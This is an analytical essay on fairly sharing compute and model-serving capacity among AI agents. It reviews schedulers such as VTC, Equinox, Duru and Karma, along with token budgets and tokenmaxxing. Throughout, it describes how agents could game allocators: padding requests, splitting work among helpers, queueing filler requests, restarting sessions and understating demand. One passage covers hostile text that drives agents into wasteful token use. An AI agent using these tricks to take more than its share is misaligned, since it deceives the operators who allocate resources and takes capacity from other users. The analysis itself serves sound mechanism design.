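| Rule | Utilisation | Average wait (minutes) | Average slowdown | Gap between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 76.6% | 83.5 | 1.76 | 17.4 |
| First come, first served | 75.5% | 112.7 | 4.11 | 102.1 |
| Priority by job size | 73.7% | 81.1 | 1.86 | 17.4 |
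| Tuned weights | 73.7% | 82.8 | 2.05 | 24.1 |

The full-information schedule has a slightly longer wait than two of the simple rules because it optimised a different quantity, which weights some jobs more than others. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that operators should tune their existing schedulers before replacing them. The table supports keeping simple rules, but the tuned weights did no better than priority by size in any column. The simulated users never changed the size of their jobs by splitting or merging them, but real users can, so priority by size might do worse once they adapted to it.

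### What the experiment on strategic reporting tested

In their third experiment, Zachariadis and colleagues shortened the run times of 20% of the jobs and ran the schedule again. The experiment has "strategic reporting" in its title, but they state that they didn't simulate their model of it, so no simulated user chose how much to pad. The average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes. Many jobs whose own run times hadn't changed also started earlier or later than before, because the shorter jobs freed capacity and the scheduler reordered the queue. When the scheduler kept the original order, the average wait fell further, to 173 minutes.

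This demonstrates an externality, but it doesn't estimate how much users pad, how much the padding harms other users or whether a penalty would reduce it. The simulation software can also replay the same jobs with requested times in place of actual ones, which would at least measure the harm from a given amount of padding. None of the published result tables includes that comparison.

In another part of the experiment, 500 jobs had deadlines and values. The full-information schedule finished all of them on time and kept the full value of 2,388 units. The practical rules finished about 340 on time and kept between 1,552 and 1,612 units, or about two thirds of the value. Yet they scored better on the usual measures, with utilisation of about 82%, compared with 61% for the full-information schedule, and an average wait of about 560 minutes, compared with 1,055. An allocator whose reputation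 depended on short waits and high utilisation would have no reason to reduce the missed deadlines and lost value.

Zachariadis and colleagues take the lost value as a reason to test schedulers that account for value, but their results are less encouraging. One practical rule prioritized jobs by deadline and another by value, and neither finished more jobs on time than first come, first served. The full-information schedule also relied on knowledge that no live scheduler has. Asking users how valuable or urgent their jobs are would invite exaggeration, which is the principal risk according to the project.

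The fourth experiment linked two clusters, one quiet and one busy. Without the link, the average wait was 127.8 minutes. Sending each job wherever it would probably finish first cut this to 4 minutes, but it also sent 5,974 jobs from the quiet cluster to the busy one. A stricter rule, which moved a job only if the move saved enough time and the receiving cluster had room, reduced those transfers to 1,748 and raised the average wait to 9 minutes. Adding a toll for each move reduced the transfers to 739 and raised the average wait to 18.9 minutes.

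When both clusters were busy, free movement cut the average wait from 133.8 to 51.3 minutes, and the toll cut it to 71.6. But when only one of the two busy clusters had GPUs, requiring a minimum saving gave a shorter average wait than free movement (1.0 minutes instead of 1.3), with about half as many transfers. The simulations didn't measure harm to each cluster's own users, so there are no figures to support the case for protecting them.

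Placement rules of this kind also depend on a measure, because they estimate finishing times from the unfinished work on each cluster. If the estimate uses requested run times, padded requests make a cluster look fuller than it is, and the rule sends other people's jobs elsewhere.

### Number of agents

When capacity is divided equally among agents, an agent can get more by splitting its work among helpers. Fair queueing with one queue per program has the same problem. Suppose an endpoint serves 1,200 tokens a second to four agents, A to D, which get 300 each but could use more. If D starts three helpers, the endpoint serves seven agents at about 171 tokens a second each. D and its helpers together get 686, while A, B and C each lose 129. With nine helpers, D's group would get 923.

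Starting a helper takes D little more than another copy of its instructions. If the other three agents do the same, all four are back at 300 tokens a second, but they now use some of those tokens for twelve extra sets of instructions.

An allocator can see in the logs that a group of related agents started together, but honest work often produces the same pattern. Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing* describes how coding agents start subagents to handle different parts of a task. The allocator therefore can't infer a motive from the number of subagents. It can remove the gain from starting extra agents by giving one share to each root agent, the agent that started the others.

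### Tokens consumed

In early 2026, several technology companies treated token use as a sign of good work. Managers at Meta and Shopify began to consider AI use in performance reviews, according to Deccan Herald, and staff at Meta and OpenAI competed on internal leaderboards of token use. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, citing The Information, reports that a Meta employee created a leaderboard, since taken down, that awarded digital badges and titles.

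Using tokens takes little effort once agents do the work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told Deccan Herald that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. That averages about 1,157 tokens a second, nearly the full capacity of the endpoint in the running example. An OpenAI engineer who topped the company's usage ranking processed 210 billion tokens in a week, the amount 300 such agents would use.

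The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran agents on unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked consumption on leaderboards. Officially, the counts played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway. The evidence comes from employees' accounts and doesn't show how much of the use was unnecessary, but it suggests that a published ranking can distort behaviour even without a formal reward.

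The audit would have flagged this measure at once. An employee can raise their token count by leaving an agent running at the employer's expense, and the usage log looks the same as that of someone with a lot of real work. Token counts also track cost poorly, since a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model.

Companies soon changed course. In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard and that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use. A month later, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) described costs that rose without a similar rise in productivity. A Bain consultant gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, or $4 million a month. A cap limits the bill, but it restricts a developer who needs many tokens for a hard problem as much as one who wastes them.

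Basing tomorrow's share on today's use is the same mistake, because it gives B a reason to rerun tests that have already passed.

Outsiders can also raise an agent's token use. Agents read web pages, emails and messages from other agents, and a hostile author can write text that draws them into long reasoning or pointless repeated searches. This costs the author almost nothing because the agent's owner pays for the tokens. A rival may also profit if, for example, C has a fixed daily budget and D can use whatever C leaves free, since D gains when C runs out of tokens by noon.

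The allocator's choice of measure can make this worse. If the allocator treats heavy use as a sign of need, C's share grows and the attack takes capacity from everyone. If it lowers the priority of heavy users, as fairshare does, C loses its tokens and then its place in the queue.

An attack of this kind can look like a difficult task in the logs. Recording tokens per finished task by the source of the text helps show which websites or senders to investigate, namely those behind many tasks with unusually high token use. Limits on tokens and steps per task contain the damage, but they also let an attacker make a task fail by pushing the agent to its limit. An agent that reaches the limit should return what it has and report the source, since restarting would use the same number of tokens again.

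### Remedies and the gaps they leave

Under a reservation charge, an agent is billed for the resources it keeps from others, whether or not it uses them. Zachariadis and colleagues argue that current accounting, which charges for occupancy, rewards excessive requests, but this seems only partly right. A charge for processors held should discourage a user from holding idle ones. However, if the charge stops when the job ends, padding the requested run time adds nothing to it, so a charge meant to deter padding has to cover the full requested time. As D's job showed, such a charge can also stop agents from requesting a margin for honest uncertainty.

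A charge also influences only users who want to keep their money or credits. At DiRAC, a British computing service for physics and astronomy, credits expire every quarter, and using less than 50% of a small allocation or 80% of a large one triggers a review. A user with spare credits in the last week of a quarter therefore has a reason to run jobs even if they aren't useful.

A penalty can lower an agent's future priority if what it requests often differs from what it consumes. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend graduated penalties, a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers who can't yet estimate their needs. IRIS, another British research service, already considers past overuse and underuse in new allocations. An agent that requested too much time can avoid the penalty by keeping its job running until that time is up, which wastes the time it didn't need. The grace period also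 gives an agent a reason to return under a new name, and lower future priority doesn't deter an agent that is about to shut down.

Verified identity ties every agent to a known owner. This deals with agents that take new names or use hidden helpers, because the allocator can assign shares, charges and penalties to the owner, who remains after the agent has gone. But it doesn't make requests more accurate, and two owners can still cooperate, for example by passing work to whichever has more priority that day. The allocator also has to decide what counts as one owner, since a company with ten departments will want ten shares while an independent researcher has only one.

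Using several measures can make distortion harder, depending on how the allocator combines them. If it adds them up, as Slurm does, an agent only has to distort the one that takes the least effort per point of priority. Setting a minimum for each forces the agent to distort all of them. Minimums help most when the easy ways to raise one measure lower another. For instance, running empty loops raises utilisation but reduces the number of jobs an agent finishes per hour. The agent could raise that number again by splitting jobs, so at least one measure should come from someone it doesn't control, such as the customer who accepts or rejects A's answers.

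Minimum standards can also exclude honest agents with unusual work. D may finish one long literature search a day, which looks unproductive next to A's thousands of short replies. The operator can compare D with its own past or with similar agents, but then the operator must also audit D's description of its work.

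## Scheduling tokens and inference capacity

In the running example, the endpoint serves 1,200 tokens a second whatever the agents send. The speed of a real model server, however, depends on how much it has to read and write and how much memory the conversations take up.

### How a model server shares its work

A server handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on all the tokens before it. The server keeps its intermediate results for every token in the KV (key-value) cache, an area of the chip's memory, so it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Decode is slow mainly because every step has to load this cache.

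The server generates many answers at once to make better use of the chip. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common method, continuous batching. Each step adds one token to every answer in the batch, and when an answer is complete, a waiting request can take its place. In the paper's version, a request stays in the batch until its answer is complete.

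Memory limits batch size. When the cache fills up, the server discards some stored results, typically the least recently used, and has to reload or recompute them later. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a heavy user can push out a light user's results this way.

Agent A's speed therefore depends on the other requests in its batch. Lee and colleagues ran 32 requests at a time and lengthened each conversation from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each writing step then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long for two of the three models they tested, but 1.1 times as long for the third, which compresses its cache.

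### What a limit counts

Many providers limit how many requests each customer can make per minute. Suppose the limit is 30 and each request uses 2,000 tokens for C and 200 for A. C can use 1,000 tokens a second, and A only 100. The limit also gives agents a reason to pack more work into each request, and it restricts B even when nobody else is using the endpoint.

A token limit accounts for the difference between long and short requests, but the operator has to decide how to weight tokens read and tokens written. Suppose C reads 3,900 tokens and writes 100, while B reads 100 and writes 3,900. Both use 4,000 tokens. If each written token counts as two units and each read token as one, C's request counts as 4,100 units and B's as 7,900. If each written token counts as four, the totals are 4,300 and 15,700.

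*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight of two, and *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses four. Both base their weights on providers' prices, which may not match the load on a particular server.

### The Virtual Token Counter

Fair queueing works out when each packet would finish, so it has to know the packet's length. A model server doesn't know how long an answer will be until it has written it. The Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which Sheng and colleagues designed, therefore charges for work as it happens. The server keeps a counter for each client, which may be an agent or an owner, and follows three rules:

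1. When a request arrives from a client that has none waiting, the server raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher. If nobody is waiting, the server uses the counter of the last client to leave the queue.
2. When the batch has room, the server takes the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest counter and adds the request's input tokens to that counter. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
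3. After every writing step, the server adds the weighted output tokens to the counters of the clients that received them.

Suppose an input token counts as one unit, an output token counts as two, and the batch holds one request at a time. Each of B's requests has 200 input tokens and 400 output tokens, for a total of 1,000 units. Each of C's has 400 input tokens and 50 output tokens, for a total of 500. B goes first when the counters are equal.

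| Event | B's counter | C's counter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Server handles a request from B | 1,000 | 0 |
| Server handles a request from C | 1,000 | 500 |
| Server handles a request from C | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Server handles a request from B | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Server handles two requests from C | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends nothing, and the server handles six requests from C | 2,000 | 5,000 |
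| B returns | 5,000 | 5,000 |

When both counters reach 2,000, C has completed four requests and B two, but they have received equal service. The last row shows the effect of the first rule. Without it, B would return with a counter of 2,000 and could run at least three requests in a row while C waited. After a long absence, B could keep C waiting for hours. The rule prevents this by giving B no credit for service it didn't use, so B also gets nothing for having left the endpoint free.

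In a real batch, the counters lag behind the work, because the server doesn't charge for an answer until it writes it. A client with a low counter can fill much of the batch before its counter catches up. Sheng and colleagues prove that this lag has a limit. If two clients always have requests waiting, the service they receive over any period differs by at most

2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M)

where w_in and w_out are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest input and M is the number of tokens that fit in a batch. The gap doesn't grow with the length of the period. They also prove that a scheduler which keeps the batch full and never interrupts a request can't guarantee a gap smaller than w_out × M, so VTC's guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible.

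In one VTC test setup, the cache holds 10,000 tokens. With an output weight of two, the bound on the service gap is 40,000 units. If the endpoint had a cache of this size and each agent's fair share were 300 output tokens a second, or 600 units, the gap could reach 67 seconds of service in the worst case. VTC therefore guarantees equal service over an hour but not over a minute.

### Equal counts and unequal work

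Wei and colleagues object that clients with equal token counts can receive very different service. In their tests, writing the output took over 90% of the time from request to finished answer, while reading the input determined how much the server could process in total. Two clients with the same count can therefore wait for very different times and put different loads on the hardware.

VTC can partly meet this objection, because an operator can replace its fixed weights with any formula based on a request's input and output lengths, including one fitted to measured resource use. But such a formula leaves out the effect of the other requests in the batch, which Lee and colleagues found can be large.

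Equinox, the scheduler that Wei and colleagues propose, gives each client two counters. The first reflects the client's experience and increases with each request by

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × seconds)

where the seconds are the time the request has waited plus its predicted running time. The second increases with the predicted throughput and use of the chip. Equinox serves the client with the lowest weighted sum, in which the first counter usually has a weight of 0.7. It predicts the length of each answer with small language models.

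Wei and colleagues tested Equinox with one client that mostly read and another that mostly wrote. The average gap in weighted tokens was 1,106 under VTC and 151 under Equinox. With a weaker length predictor, Equinox's gap rose to 1,005, so most of the improvement came from accurate prediction. Adding the weaker predictor to VTC raised its gap to 2,993. Wei and colleagues also report that Equinox was 13% fairer than VTC, but this is weaker evidence because they calculated it from Equinox's own score, which VTC isn't designed to equalise.

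The discount for waiting would fail the audit in the previous section. A request with 100 input and 400 output tokens counts as 1,700 units before the discount. If it spends 10 seconds waiting and running, Equinox charges 850. If the agent submits it 90 seconds earlier and it finishes at the same moment, Equinox charges 155. Equinox therefore charges an agent that floods the queue early less per token than one that sends requests when it needs them.

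### Fair turns and the cache

Taking turns can also waste work. Suppose B wants to try five fixes and sends five requests that all begin with the same 6,000-token history. C has five requests with a 6,000-token history of its own, and the cache can't hold both histories. If the server alternates between B and C, it reads a history for each of the ten requests, or 60,000 tokens in all. If it handles all of B's requests and then all of C's, it reads each history once, or 12,000 tokens.

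A server that always prefers the request with the longest cached beginning avoids this waste, but an agent can monopolise it by sending a stream of requests that begin the same way. Cao and colleagues propose a compromise called Deficit Longest Prefix Match (DLPM). Each client has a balance, and the server takes waiting requests with the longest cached beginning first, skipping clients whose balance is zero or less. It deducts from a client's balance for newly read and written tokens, but not for cached ones. Once all the waiting clients have used up their balances, the server adds a fixed amount, called the quantum, to each.

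A larger quantum allows longer runs of similar requests but also larger gaps in service. The bound becomes

2 × (w_in × L + w_out × M + quantum)

The gap can reach 84,000 units, about twice VTC's limit, with the same cache, inputs of up to 2,000 tokens and a quantum of 20,000 units. In return, Cao and colleagues measured up to 2.87 times VTC's throughput. The gain should be largest for agents that explore several options from the same starting point, and small for clients whose requests have little in common.

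Not deducting cached tokens from an agent's balance makes sense if the balance measures computation, but those tokens still take up memory. An agent with a long history can fill much of the cache while its balance barely changes. Two agents with the same instructions also each have a reason to wait for the other to go first, since only the first has the tokens for those instructions deducted.

### Delays that add up

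Even a fair division of tokens can leave a light user waiting. Bali and colleagues ran a light client alongside one that sent far more. Under their system, FairInference, the light client got the first token of its answer after 3.2 seconds. The wait was 28 times as long under VTC, 32 times under DLPM and 66 times on a server with no fairness rule. VTC more than halved the wait compared with no rule, but the client still waited about a minute and a half.

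FairInference guarantees timing instead of token counts. If a client that stays within its fair share would get a token after d seconds on its own part of the hardware, it gets that token within d + δ seconds on the shared server. The operator chooses δ. Setting δ to zero amounts to a fixed split, and larger values let the server share more. To meet the guarantee, FairInference gives every token a deadline and, where necessary, reserves part of the cache for a client so that others can't push its results out.

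This works well for A if it answers each customer with a single call. But an agent such as D makes many calls, each of which needs the result of the one before. With a δ of 3 seconds and 40 calls in a row, D's task could finish two minutes late even if every call meets the server's guarantee.

### Slowdown over a whole task

Duru, the scheduler that Lee and colleagues built, tracks delay over the agent's whole task. It starts from slowdown, but slowdown alone can't show unfairness because a busy server slows everyone. Duru therefore compares each agent with ideal sharing, in which all active agents get equal parts of the server at every moment. The normalised slowdown is

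service the agent was entitled to / work it received

with both measured in seconds of running alone. Suppose four agents share one server, so each is entitled to a quarter of it whenever it has a request waiting or running. D's requests would take 60 seconds alone but take 300 when sharing, which is a slowdown of 5. D was entitled to 75 seconds of work and received 60, so its normalised slowdown is 1.25. A's requests would take 10 seconds alone and take 30. A was entitled to 7.5 seconds of work and received 10, which gives 0.75, so A is ahead of its fair share and D is behind. Time spent running tools doesn't count.

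Duru gives each root agent an equal share of the server and splits that share among the root and its active helpers. If D starts three helpers, D and the helpers are each entitled to a sixteenth of the server, and the group is still entitled to a quarter.

The server can't observe how long a task would have taken alone, so it estimates this from measurements the operator makes in advance. It adds up the estimates step by step as the agent works, without predicting what the agent will do next. On the main test model, the estimates for whole sessions were off by about 2% on average and by at most 4.2%.

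Duru serves the agents that are furthest behind first, both when it assigns requests to machines and when each machine fills its batch. If a request doesn't fit, a smaller one can go ahead of it. If a waiting agent's score reaches 1 and there is still no room, Duru admits it anyway and pauses other agents that are busy with tools.

The last rule matters because efficient caching can starve newcomers. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, keeping each agent's cache while it ran a tool lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of agents stay below, from 6.6 to 10.7.

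Lee and colleagues compared Duru with a leading scheduler in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. Duru reduced the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by 44.4% on average (geometric mean). The reduction was between 13.8% and 79.5% in 14 combinations. In the other, fairness got worse because long inputs kept interrupting the generation of other agents' answers, which reordering the queue couldn't prevent. Duru's throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the other scheduler's.

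They also simulated two days of traffic from a coding assistant, adding hardware when agents fell too far behind. Under Duru, 97.4% of tasks took at most five times as long as they would have alone, using 76 GPUs on average. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a widely used serving system, reached 93.4% with 89 GPUs. Fairer ordering can apparently save some hardware, but this result comes from a simulator and a single trace.

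### Whether agents could game the slowdown signal

The server calculates both parts of the score itself, so an agent can't misreport them. Padding doesn't help either, because extra tokens count as work received, which lowers the agent's score and its priority. This makes slowdown a better basis for shares than utilisation.

An agent can still raise its score by pretending to wait for the server. Suppose D has received exactly its fair share, 60 seconds of work, and now runs a tool for two minutes. If D meanwhile keeps a filler request in the queue and withdraws it before the server starts on it, D gains 30 seconds of entitlement, and its score rises from 1 to 1.5. The operator can prevent this by leaving withdrawn requests out of the calculation.

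An agent could also benefit from starting a new session. A new agent has no completed work to divide by, so Duru uses the estimated work of its next five steps. If that is 2 seconds, waiting 8 seconds at a quarter share brings its score to 1 and gets it admitted. At the same share, an agent with 60 seconds of completed work and a score of 0.8 would have to wait 48 seconds. D might therefore do better by splitting a long search into short sessions, if faster admission outweighs the extra work of rereading its notes.

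The score also depends on knowing which helpers belong to which root agent. A helper that appears as a root agent gets a full share of its own. Tying sessions to verified owners would deal with both problems. Lee and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, in which agents can't adapt to the scheduler, so their results don't show how often real agents would try to exploit these weaknesses.

### Fixed budgets inside a team

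So far the scheduler has divided a rate, but a team of agents may also have a fixed total number of tokens for a task, and then it needs a rule for passing the budget on. Suppose D may use 100,000 tokens and starts three helpers. If each helper gets the same limit as D, the team can use 400,000. A simple contract prevents this by taking whatever D gives a helper out of D's own budget, letting a helper pass on only what it has left, and returning unused tokens to D. The total then stays within 100,000 however many helpers there are.

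The contract doesn't determine how much each part of the work should get. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, treat this as an optimisation problem. They assume that spending x on a phase yields a quality of

a(1 − e^(−bx))

where a is the most the phase can contribute and b is how quickly it gets there. In the simpler of their two versions, the total is highest when the last token spent on each phase adds the same amount of quality, except that a phase gets nothing if even its first token would add less.

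Suppose B drafts a fix and then reviews it. Both phases have a = 1, but b is 0.5 per thousand tokens for drafting and 0.25 for reviewing. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the best split is about 1,590 for drafting and 410 for reviewing. With 10,000, it is about 4,260 and 5,740. Drafting gets about 80% of the smaller budget but 43% of the larger one, so no fixed percentage is best for both.

ZEBRA uses a language model to estimate the curves, then calculates how to split the budget. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested it on 150 programming tasks with half the money each would normally use. The better of the two versions kept 94.4% of the normal quality, compared with 88.1% when a language model chose the split directly. On easy tasks there was no clear difference.

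Estimating the curves adds about a third to a budget of this size, a cost the comparison leaves out. ZEBRA still beat an equal split that had 60% more money. But on a set of research questions, its advantage at half budget was no longer statistically significant once the estimates came out of the same budget. On the programming tasks, giving each phase its usual share of spending matched one version of ZEBRA and came close to the other. An operator who already has spending records should probably try that first.

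In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a single model that had to divide one budget among six problems. They set the budget at 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. They also ran each problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate the best division in hindsight. That division scored higher than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons.

The best division chosen in hindsight looks better than it is, though, because it rests on only five runs per problem at each level and so partly selects lucky runs. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The order of the problems provides better evidence. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, so those near the end were no harder on average. Yet without tools, every model solved the last problem less often than the first at both budgets. When the budget was tight, models spent between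 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of about 17%.

They also tried making three models look briefly at every problem before spending more on any of them. This helped all three on programming problems, where one went from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers out of six. It helped only one model in mathematics and one in abstract reasoning. A first look at a programming problem can include a test run, which shows whether more work is likely to help. For B, an operator could set aside a small first allowance for each bug and release the rest after seeing the test results. The same rule may not suit D, because it is hard to predict from the first few searches how a review will turn out.

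### Flat fees and heavy use

Model providers face the same problem with their customers. A flat monthly fee gives subscribers no reason to limit their use, because another token costs them nothing. That may work while people type their own questions, since they have to stop and sleep, but agents can keep running, and a subscriber can run several. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed at least three agents at once in a given week.

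One remedy is a session limit, which caps use within a window of a few hours. With four subscribers and a five-hour window, the endpoint could serve each subscriber 5.4 million tokens per window. But if all four used their full allowance in the first hour, they would need 6,000 tokens a second, five times what the endpoint can serve. A session limit therefore needs to be combined with a rate limit or a fair scheduler.

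Token metering charges for each token, so the subscriber pays for heavy use. A metered agent needs a spending cap because its owner could face a large bill if it gets stuck in a loop.

A larger allowance during quiet hours can move work such as D's overnight searches away from the times when A's customers are waiting. The extra allowance is of little use to A, which can't choose when customers write. If it starts at the same time for every agent, those that have saved up work will create a new peak, so staggered starting times would be better.

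Lee and colleagues surveyed the services providers offered in 2026 and found that many set different prices for different levels of delay. Google and Amazon customers could pay for priority, use a standard service whose speed varied with load, or choose a cheaper "flex" service that could be slow or restricted at busy times. Together AI and Alibaba discounted bulk jobs that could finish later. Customers who needed a guarantee could reserve capacity with Microsoft Azure or Google, or rent whole chips from Together AI or Nebius.

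Priority service costs more and slower service is discounted, so D's owner saves money by sending overnight work there instead of marking it urgent.

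## Allocating without money

Priority prices don't work for four agents of one company that have no money of their own, and a university that shares a cluster among its labs may not want the richest lab to run first. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) similarly objects that tradable road permits give wealthy drivers a lasting advantage.

An obvious substitute for payment is to ask each agent to rate its requests from 1 to 10 and serve the highest ratings first, but this has two flaws. As Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, a 7 may mean different things to different labs, and a lab can report 10 every time. Once all four agents report 10, the endpoint serves them in random order. If an urgent job is lost unless it runs at once, each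 agent then gets only a quarter of its urgent jobs served.

An agent must therefore give something up to claim urgency. Without money, the natural choice is some of its own future use of the resource.

### Karma

Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, built an allocator that remembers who has used how much. Time runs in rounds, and every agent has a fair share of f units per round. The operator chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and Karma guarantees each agent the fraction α of its fair share whenever it wants it. The rest goes into a pool, along with any guaranteed units that agents don't need. Credits then change as follows:

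- Every agent receives (1 − α)f credits a round, as compensation for the part of its share that it has no guarantee of.
- An agent earns one credit for each guaranteed unit it gives up that another agent uses.
- An agent pays one credit for each unit it takes from the pool.

If the pool can't satisfy everyone, the next unit goes to the agent with the most credits. Each agent starts with enough credits to never run out, so the balances serve only to rank the agents.

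In the paper's example, three users share six units a round, α is one half, and each user starts with six credits. Each wants ten units in total over five rounds, but user 3 wants most of its units at the end.

| Round | Credits at the start (users 1, 2, 3) | Karma | Max-min fairness in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 9 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
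| 4 | 6, 7, 11 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Total units | | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 9, 5 |

Max-min fairness divides the last two rounds without regard to the first three, so user 3 ends up with half as much as user 1. Karma gives each user eight units.

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that Karma never leaves capacity idle while any agent has unmet demand. They also prove that in every round it maximizes the smallest total allocation any agent has received so far, given the earlier rounds. An agent can't gain by overstating its demand, because the extra units are useless to it and taking them lowers its priority later.

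An agent can gain by understating its demand, because skipping a round gives it priority in the next. The gain is at most 50%, and to get it the agent has to know everyone's future demand. With four agents, a wrong guess can leave it with a third of what it would have gotten by reporting honestly. If several agents collude, the limit on the gain rises to 100%. All these proofs assume that α is 0 and that agents lie only for their own benefit.

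The test used a shared memory cache and the recorded demands of 100 customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company. The best-served user had 7.8 times the throughput of the worst-served under fixed equal shares, 4.3 times under max-min fairness and 1.8 times under Karma. Karma and max-min fairness both used about 95% of the memory. Users who had always requested at least their fair share, even when they needed less, had 17% to 60% more of their demand met once they reported their true demand. The recorded demands cover only 15 minutes, and the test included no other kind of misreporting.

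Karma can also leave an agent worse off than a fixed equal share would. Suppose C and D share 1,200 tokens in each of two periods. In the first, C is idle and D uses only its half, so 600 tokens go unused. In the second, both want all 1,200. With α at 0 or one half, Karma gives C 900 tokens and D 300, because C has used less so far. D gets 900 tokens over the two periods, when a fixed half would have given it 1,200, even though it never used more than that half.

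*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) notes that Karma keeps the equal-part guarantee when α is 1 but can break it at lower values. Zahedi and Freeman propose that an agent should earn a claim only for capacity that others used. In the example, C earns nothing for being idle, and the two agents split the second period equally. Their mechanism, LendRecoup, follows this principle and never leaves capacity idle while someone wants it, but it isn't strategyproof. They prove that no mechanism that treats all agents alike can have all three properties.

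Karma also covers only one resource. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) extends the α = 0 version to several resources and finds that it remains Pareto efficient and envy-free but is not strategyproof.

### Requests of unequal value

Karma treats all units of a resource as equally valuable. Sivan and colleagues object that this is unrealistic in a company, where a training run for a product launch may matter far more than a routine experiment. They call Karma a chip-hour mechanism, which gives each agent a right to a certain amount of chip time and some freedom over when to use it. They prove that no such mechanism can be Pareto efficient, even when requests have only two possible values, high and low.

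In their first example, as in the earlier one with C and D, agent 1 has its high-value work in the first round and agent 2 in the second. Each agent wants both units in both rounds, and a unit is worth 1 for high-value work and, say, 0.1 for low-value work. Because the agents' requests look identical, the mechanism splits every round equally, and each agent gets 1.1 instead of the 2 it would get from having both units in its high-value round.

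This example assumes that agents state their demand truthfully. Under Karma with α at 0, agent 2 would do better by falsely requesting nothing in the first round. Agent 1 would then take both units, agent 2 would have priority in the second round, and both would collect 2, which avoids the harm shown in the example.

Sivan and colleagues therefore add a second example in which it causes the damage. In the first round, agent 1 has low-value work and agent 2 has none. In the second, both have high-value work. If agent 1 uses the two idle units in the first round, it gains 0.2 but loses its claim to the second, where an equal split would have brought it 1. So it requests nothing, and the two units go unused. D faced the same choice earlier and did better by leaving the endpoint idle.

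The fixed exchange rate causes the problems in both examples. One credit buys one unit in every round, so an agent spends as many credits on capacity nobody else wants as on capacity everybody wants, and it can't offer more when its work is important. Changing α swaps one problem for the other. Setting α to 1 would let agent 1 safely use the idle units in the second example, since it would still have its full share in the next round. But in the first example, agent 2 would then gain nothing by stepping aside, and the agents would be back at 1.1 each. A mechanism could instead favour agents that have already used the most, but then agents would request units they don't need to stay ahead.

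Allocation can also be unfair when all requests are worth the same. Suppose four agents share four units a round for four rounds. Agent 1 needs the resource only in the first round, while the others request all four units every round. The allocator can't predict that agent 1 won't return, so it gives agent 1 one unit, although an equal division of the total would give it four. With a budget of credits and varying prices, agent 1 could spend its whole budget in the first round. Google's Quota Marketplace works on this principle, but it relies on agents to predict their own demand.

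### Credits that agents can bid

Other schemes called karma let agents choose how much karma to spend. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, two users at a time compete for a resource. A user gains karma by yielding and loses it by taking the resource. The users bid in an auction, so each can decide how much karma to spend now. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes the usual version, in which the highest bidders win and the system redistributes the karma they spend among all users. It adds that few people use such schemes yet.

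Bidding solves the problem with the ratings. An agent can still claim that every request is urgent, but then it runs out of credits. Each agent also only has to compare its own requests with each other, so it doesn't matter whether A's 7 equals B's 4.

Guo, Conitzer and Reeves introduced the standard model of repeated allocation without money in 2009. In each round, one indivisible item is available to n agents. Each agent privately learns how much it values the item that round, and these values are independent across rounds and agents. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer later showed how to turn any mechanism that uses money into one that uses credits, with an efficiency loss that becomes negligible over many rounds. Their method requires the operator to know how each agent's values are distributed, which is hard to learn from agents that have reasons to lie.

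More recent work drops that requirement and gives each agent a separate guarantee, measured against its ideal utility. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer also introduced this benchmark. Here it is the agent's total value from its best 1/n of rounds, divided by the total number of rounds. An operator can use it without comparing values between agents.

### A limit that no allocator can beat

Even an allocator that knows everything can't always give every agent its ideal utility. Suppose that in each round, each of n agents has an urgent request worth 1 unit with probability 1/n, and otherwise has nothing. The endpoint can serve one request per round, and any request not served at once is lost. An average of one urgent request arrives per round, which matches the endpoint's capacity, but several can arrive in the same round, and then all but one are lost.

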